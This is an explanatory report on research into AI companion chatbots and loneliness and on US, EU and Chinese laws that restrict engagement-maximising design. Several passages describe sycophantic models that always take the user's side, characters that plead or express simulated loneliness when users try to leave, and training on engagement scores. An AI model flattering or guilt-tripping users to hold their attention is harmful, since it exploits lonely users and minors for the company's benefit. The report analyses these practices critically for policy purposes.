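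Few of these users had treated ChatGPT as a friend. Most used it mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. If small exchanges like these explain the result, an assistant can make people slightly lonelier even if it isn't warm or designed to hold their attention. People with older accounts benefited more from the break, but people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not.

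The effect is small and only just statistically significant. Participants knew how long they were giving up AI, which could have influenced their answers. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group. The result also doesn't show that a widow who talks to a character every evening would be less lonely without it.

Flattering AI may make people less satisfied with their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal dilemmas with a model in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those whose model always took their side rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral model. They spent just as much time with other people. They also came to feel almost as well understood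 by the model as by people they knew, which seemed to explain part of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, so users may choose the kind of model that lowers their satisfaction with their friends.

| Trial | People and length | Model | Comparison | Loneliness or social life |
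|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | Llama 3.1 | Warm and cold versions | No measurable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | ChatGPT | Voice or text, and type of topic | No significant difference |
| Li | 296 students, two weeks | Supportive chatbot | Human peer, or a journal | Only the peer reduced loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks | GPT-4o | Flattering, neutral or challenging model, or none | Less satisfaction with flattery than with neutrality |
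| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, two weeks | Whatever they already used | 14 days or one day without AI | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

The differences in comparison group explain much of the apparent conflict. If any chatbot, warm or cold, replaces a few conversations with people, Zhao and colleagues would detect the loss but Kirk and colleagues would not, because the loss would be the same in all of Kirk's groups. The effects are also small. Even the clearest would be hard to notice in one person's life, though it could add up across a billion users.

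### Are heavy users lonelier because they use it more?

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whatever group they were in. The trial was randomised, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so this finding is a correlation. It doesn't establish the claim, common in news reports, that chatbots make heavy users lonely. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang and colleagues are wary of the conclusion that more use is necessarily harmful.

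Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 users are lonely. Because they have free evenings, half of the lonely users chat heavily, while a tenth of the others do. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%), so heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely.

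*Living with AI Companions*, one of the few studies to cover months of use of a real companion app, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who chatted more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavier users at that point reported lower wellbeing. Heavy use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing later, after the researchers allowed for people's earlier wellbeing and current use. They measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatting replaced that time or people without company chatted more.

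About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. People who had chatted intensively were more likely to have continued, but people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to have done so. This is more consistent with habit than with a need for a friend, although 63% of the original group didn't answer the second survey and may have differed from those who did.

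### What people who feel addicted report

Severe harm to a few people barely changes an average. If one user in 200 had suffered a drop in wellbeing of one standard deviation, about ten people in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have been affected, and the average would have fallen by only 0.005 standard deviations. Accounts from people in trouble can reveal harms that trials of this size miss.

Shen and colleagues collected 334 Reddit entries, of which 197 describe symptoms. In 55% of these, chatbots dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour. About a third described conflict with work, school or other parts of life, 23% described being unable to cut down, and 19% described distress when the person couldn't use the chatbot. One user said doing anything else made their chest hurt. Two who were trying to quit dreamed about relapsing.

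Shen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of addiction. The largest group, with 125 entries, involved people who were absorbed in role-play with fictional characters and often preferred the story to their own lives. Some had already struggled with excessive daydreaming, which the characters made more vivid. Another 86 entries involved people who were attached to a character as a friend or partner and were often lonely. Only 13 involved compulsively asking for information. Critics who focus on lonely people with AI girlfriends may therefore be overlooking the larger group absorbed in role-play.

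What people found helpful also varied. Thirteen entries called cutting down or deleting the app helpful, and 15 called it unhelpful. Among role-players, 18 of 19 entries praised hobbies or other outlets such as writing and drawing. All four people with AI companions who tried making real connections said it helped, while all three role-players who tried it said it didn't. These numbers are tiny, but on this evidence, telling everyone to go out and meet people seems like poor advice.

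People who tried to delete a Character.AI account saw a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message was part of the app's account settings, not improvised by a character.

None of this shows how common addiction is. The researchers searched for words like "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only entries in which people said they had the problem, which excluded contented users. Nobody knows how many users the entries represent. The 55% is a share of complaints that mention symptoms, not of all users. Nobody examined the people who wrote the entries, and Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues have argued that there is too little evidence of impaired lives to speak of chatbot addiction. Some entries do describe neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to stop, which partly answers that objection.

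### When a company changes or withdraws a character

A company can alter thousands of people's AI companions at once, as Replika did when it limited sexual content in 2023. Later that year the companion app Soulmate closed, and some of its users mourned their characters as if they had died. General-purpose products can cause the same distress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

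Grief over losing a character shows that the user was attached to it, but doesn't show that the character harmed them while it was available. People also grieve for friends who were good for them. The loss is still a downside of the relationship, and users have little control over when it happens. A company that encourages attachment and then withdraws the character imposes that loss on the people who trusted the company most. It could reduce the damage by giving notice, letting people export their conversations and keeping the old version available for a while.

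The shutdown in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that how a relationship with an AI ends may matter. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Pleading with a user is a poor way for a character to end a relationship, but so is answering a farewell coldly. These people had used the model for only a month and knew it was part of a study, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone would respond to losing a partner of three years.

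Companies usually release updates in stages, so they could run a better study by comparing users who get a changed character first with similar users still waiting for it. They could ask both groups about sleep, mood and contact with friends. Without such a comparison, grieving users' forum posts can show how severe the distress can be, but not how many users feel it.

### Children, years and real apps

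All the trials in the table were of adults or university students. A 13-year-old who is still learning how to make up after a quarrel might be affected differently by an AI companion that never quarrels, so the small average effects in adults are not reassurance about children. Researchers can't ethically give children a companion app to see whether it hurts them, but they could randomly give a safer version to some of the teenagers who already use one.

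The trials are also short. Four weeks may be too little time for someone to lose touch with friends, or to gain the confidence to make new ones. Even *Living with AI Companions* covers only a year, and some users have spent longer than that with one character.

Most of the trials used ordinary assistants or models that researchers had set up, without the levels, daily payments and notifications of a commercial companion app. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a randomised trial of a companion chatbot, but it lasted only three weeks. None of these experiments compared a character trained for engagement with the same character before that training, which is the most important comparison for judging the training.

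A company could make that comparison by giving each version to a random half of its new users for six months. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference in loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, and about 6,300 to detect a difference half that size. Chai's thirty-day retention tests already had more people than that in each group.

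## Can a law define the practices it wants to stop?

American states began to regulate companion chatbots in 2025, before anyone had run a long trial of a character trained for engagement. Lawmakers had little evidence for choosing which practices to ban, and they had to define those practices without also covering ordinary conversation. California lawmakers first included a clause about unpredictable rewards, then dropped it.

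### The clause that California dropped

State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. It required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", which nearly defines variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The same clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that the senators soon extended the clause from minors to all users.

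It was unclear what counts as a reward when a chatbot can give only words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) gives the example of unsolicited messages like "I miss you". The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) at one point describes the clause as a limit on "excessive" engagement, although the bill said "increased". The difference is big because a character that asks an interesting question increases engagement, but not necessarily to excess.

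The clause about rewards was also too broad. People give a compliment when something deserves one, so compliments come at unpredictable intervals. Read literally, the clause would have covered any character that reacted naturally to a good joke.

The clause stayed in the bill until 4 September 2025, when amendments removed it along with independent audits and reminders to adults every three hours that the chatbot wasn't human. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) lists the main changes but doesn't mention the clause or explain its removal. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that industry groups had won significant concessions and that the senators made the late amendments in consultation with the governor's office.

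The industry's published objections were mostly about other parts of the bill, such as the definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of audits and the right of individuals to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attacked the clause itself as a restriction on speech. Few people seem to have fought to keep it. When the campaign group Tech Oversight withdrew its support for the bill, it named four objections to the amendments, and the loss of this clause wasn't among them. Lawmakers most likely dropped the clause as part of a wider bargain, and the free-speech risk probably made it easy to give up.

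Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October. It requires companies to show a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. The law does not limit how a character may hold these users' attention between reminders.

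### Oregon's version

Five months later, the Oregon Legislative Assembly went back to the idea in *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its limits on engagement apply when a company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. The company must then take reasonable measures to stop its AI companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" intended to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the user spends with it.

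The ban applies whether the rewards come "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so nobody has to prove that they were unpredictable. This is sensible because no published experiment has isolated the effect of unpredictability in an app. The purpose requirement exempts the natural compliment that California's clause would have covered.

Oregon also restricts how a character may respond when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete the account. The character may not send unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. This closely fits some of the replies in the farewell audit, but it leaves out teasers, which arouse curiosity instead of guilt. De Freitas and colleagues found that teasers kept people longest and put them off least, so companies have more reason to use them than the pleas Oregon bans.

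### Three cases

Oregon's law allows an AI character to tell a 15-year-old that her short story is funny, because one compliment isn't a "system". The law would forbid the company from programming the character to praise every third message so that teenagers keep writing. The hard case is a model that praises constantly because it was trained on users' ratings, although nobody planned a schedule. A court would have to decide whether behaviour learned in training counts as a system.

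A daily log-in bonus looks like a much easier case. Coins for each day's first visit are a system of rewards, and their obvious purpose is to get people to come back. They may do little to lengthen a visit, but "reinforcing behavior" covers the return itself. The company's best defence is to argue that its app awards the coins and its character has nothing to do with them. Oregon defines the AI companion separately from the platform, meaning the app or website around it, and several parts of the law mention both, but the ban on rewards mentions only the companion.

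A model could be trained on p(continue), the predicted chance that the user will write again soon, in an app with no coins, levels or streaks. The purpose would be easy to show, because the training score measures it. A reward would be harder to identify, since the law concerns rewards to the user, not the training signal that engineers call a reward. If the model has learned to flatter, its flattery may count as affirmations. If it has learned to end every message with a question or a cliffhanger, it probably delivers neither rewards nor affirmations, so Oregon's ban wouldn't reach it.

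So the law fits an app that gives out coins better than a character whose every reply the company has tuned for engagement. To cover that tuning, a clause would have to regulate the training target, for example by forbidding companies to train characters for minors on scores that predict further use.

### Proving a purpose

Oregon's law doesn't specify whose purpose counts. Read literally, it concerns a companion that delivers rewards with a purpose, so a defendant could argue that software has no purpose. It would be more sensible for a court to consider the company's purpose. The court would also have to decide how to treat mixed purposes, since a company can want teenagers both to enjoy a chat and to stay longer.

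Training records are good evidence on this point because they are hard to disguise. A company can call a score "quality", but if the labels record whether users wrote back, the score measures engagement. Investigators could also look at how much weight the score had, what instructions annotators got, and which metric a new version had to improve before release.

An A/B test shows what a feature does, not why the company wanted it. But the choice a company makes after seeing the results can be revealing. Suppose a company says that its character praises teenagers to help them study, and it tests two versions against one with no praise:

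| What the character praises | Time in the app | Homework finished |
|---|---|---|
| Any message | +8% | No change |
| Finished homework | No change | +5% |

If the company releases the version that praises any message, its own test contradicts its stated purpose. However, Oregon's wording may also forbid the better version, which praises finished homework, because that praise is meant to reinforce behaviour too. A court would probably read "behavior" to mean only use of the product, but the law doesn't include that limit.

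Oregon requires companies to publish their suicide protocols and the number of crisis referrals each year, but not their training targets or test results. To get those records, an injured user would have to sue and ask the court to order their disclosure.

California has tried wording that depends less on purpose. AB 1064, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have kept minors from using chatbots that could foreseeably do certain things, including optimising engagement in a way that overrode the bill's safety requirements, according to the California Legislature's analysis. In June 2026 a draft of another bill, SB 1119, defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's wishes for the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Under that definition, good intentions wouldn't be a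 defence if the primary effect was to optimise engagement.

The final version of SB 1119 instead targets praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". A parent can check for this by reading the conversation, without needing training records. But a model could be trained heavily for engagement without ever flattering anyone, and this wording would not cover it.

### Who is protected, and who can sue

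Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes well beyond SB 243. It requires push notifications and the character's memory of past conversations to be off by default for children, and only a parent can change these settings. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that SB 1119 was one of 13 child-safety bills enacted together, and that another bars teenagers from "addictive" social media products.

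Washington's HB 2225 is also broader than Oregon's law. According to *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, it restricts excessive praise, simulated romance, attempts to isolate a child from family, and prompts to return for emotional support. New York's law, from May 2025, came before all of these but relies on notices and a protocol for handling suicide risk.

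| Law | In force | Who is protected | Limits on holding attention | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S-3008C | November 2025 | All users | None beyond regular notices | The attorney general |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Break reminders for minors | Injured users |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | All users, with engagement limits for known or likely minors | Reward systems, guilt at goodbye; break reminders | Injured users |
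| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | All users, with engagement limits for known minors and services directed to children | Excessive praise, discouraging breaks, prompts to return | Individuals, under the state's consumer law |
| California SB 1119 | Main rules July 2027 | Children | One hour a session and two a day by default; excessive praise, discouraging breaks | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

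In Oregon, an injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't specify whether each message is a separate violation. If a character sent 20 guilt-inducing messages to each of 10,000 teenagers who could show an injury, the company would owe at least $10 million if the court counted one violation per teenager, and at least $200 million if it counted one per message. Proving an injury may be harder than counting violations. California's SB 243 gives users a similar right to sue, and the Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that a user couldn't sue merely because a notice failed to appear.

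### The EU and China

The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots. Its Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free choices. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. But the Act's rules for platforms cover services that spread users' content to the public. A marketplace of user-made characters may qualify, while a private conversation with one character is much harder to fit under those rules.

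The EU's AI Act applies directly to chatbots. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, and it bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or hardship. A regulator therefore doesn't always need to prove that a company intended to distort behaviour. However, the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that pleads once with a user to keep talking at bedtime wouldn't meet that test, but under the Act harm can build up over time, so months of lost sleep might.

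The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of these gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on dark patterns, addictive design and other unfair practices online. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree to any proposal, so the Act won't bind companies soon.

China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in draft measures on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, companies may not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or inducing dependence. A pop-up must suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. When a user of an emotional companion asks to leave, by pressing a button or saying so, the service must stop promptly.

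Such an exit rule would cover the teaser that Oregon's wording misses, and it would protect adults too. An investigator would need to check only whether the character kept going, not whether a reply expressed loneliness or served a purpose. The drawback is that the rule would also forbid a harmless "how was your day, by the way?" to someone who might have liked to answer.

### The free-speech dispute

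American courts apply one of two tests to most limits on speech. A rule that applies whatever the message, such as a limit on noise at night, must serve a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If officials have to read the message to know whether someone broke a rule, the government usually has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Few rules survive this second test, called strict scrutiny.

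The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that California's reward clause would face strict scrutiny. As recorded in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the foundation also argued that addiction to chatbots isn't clearly serious enough to justify stopping everyone, "especially adults", from experiencing them this way. The small average effects in trials with adults give this argument some support.

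Oregon answered part of the free-speech objection by limiting its ban to minors, but minors have free-speech rights too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state couldn't show that the games caused harm. Oregon would face a similar demand for evidence, and nobody has run a long trial of companion apps with children.

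A supporter could reply that a daily coin isn't speech, and that a rule about when an app gives rewards applies whatever its characters discuss. This defence works well for log-in bonuses but badly for the ban on simulated distress, because a court has to read a message to know whether it expresses loneliness. The distress ban is therefore more vulnerable, even though it best describes a manipulative goodbye. Its defenders would do better to argue that "I'll be so lonely without you", from a product that earns money when people stay, is misleading commercial speech, which has much less protection.

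Courts can draw fine distinctions between these requirements. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds for minors stand, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes by default because the judges considered it a rule about content. Notices are easier to defend, since courts usually let governments require short factual statements from businesses. That may be one reason notices survived in SB 243.

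### Vagueness, age checks and lost warmth

Companies complain that they can't comply with terms they can't define. FPF points out that Washington's law doesn't define "excessive praise", and that Oregon's ban on simulating emotional dependence could cover many common replies. But courts routinely apply vague words like "reasonable", and a precise rule would be easier to evade. Industry groups sometimes prefer vague wording themselves. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), when Padilla proposed replacing the duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexual material with a flat duty to prevent it, they objected that he was removing a reasonableness standard.

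Rules for minors also require companies to work out who is a minor. SB 243 covers only users the company knows are under 18. Critics quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) said this made it easier for companies to claim ignorance. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard closes that gap but encourages companies to study what users write for signs of their age. The trade group TechNet objects that age verification is costly and intrudes on everyone's privacy. Under SB 1119, companies can rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, or avoid checking by giving all users a child's protections. The second option protects privacy, but adults would face a two-hour limit unless the company knew they were adults.

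The most serious objection is that these laws may remove something useful. Adam's Law requires companies to prevent characters from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and from claiming a special understanding of the child. A 16-year-old with violent parents may have good reason to confide in a chatbot first. The law lets chatbots give information about abuse and neglect, but it leaves the default limits in place when no parent's account is linked, so a teenager whose parents take no interest can't get those limits relaxed. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly because he feared the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

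Supporters can reply that most of the banned lines do little to help a lonely teenager. Without them, a character can still be kind, let the child go to bed and, if a parent allows it, remember that an exam is tomorrow. The reply is less convincing for praise, because a shy child may need more encouragement than a stranger would think proportionate.

### Do reminders and limits change behaviour?

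Most users already know, without a notice, that the character is artificial. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, have argued that reminders could even hurt some users, because a lonely person would be reminded that the one who listens isn't real. This is an argument rather than a trial result, but there is also no good evidence that the reminders help.

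The break reminders that SB 243 requires every three hours will rarely appear. The California Legislature's analysis cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the app. Someone who chats for two hours in one sitting, or for 50 minutes four times a day, will never see the reminder. FPF adds that the law doesn't specify whether a short pause restarts the clock.

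Frequent reminders may not achieve much if users can dismiss them. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could enter a passcode to continue. Average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in the company's tests, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. Reminders can still help people who are ready to stop, as Meinhardt and colleagues' pop-up seemed to do.

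Limits that people set for themselves, like those in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, work better, probably in part because those people want to cut down. A teenager under a limit set by the state may not want to, and has good reason to look for a way round it.

China's experience with video games suggests that loopholes in time limits matter. In 2019 the government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data didn't identify which players were children, so adults' play could have hidden a drop among them, but a large and general fall in heavy use should have been visible. Children could get round the limit by borrowing an adult's account, for instance. The daily limit in Adam's Law is even easier to get round because it counts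 only chatbots under one company's control, so a child who has used up two hours on one app can open another company's.

Oregon and Washington could provide better evidence. From 1 January 2027, companies must remind minors in Oregon every three hours of continued chatting that they are talking to a machine, and suggest a break. Washington will require the reminder every hour, but not the suggestion. Researchers could compare how teenagers' use changes in the two neighbouring states if companies released the figures. The laws also differ in other ways, so a company could learn more by randomly varying the interval within one state, up to the legal maximum. It could measure how long teenagers chat and also ask them about their sleep.
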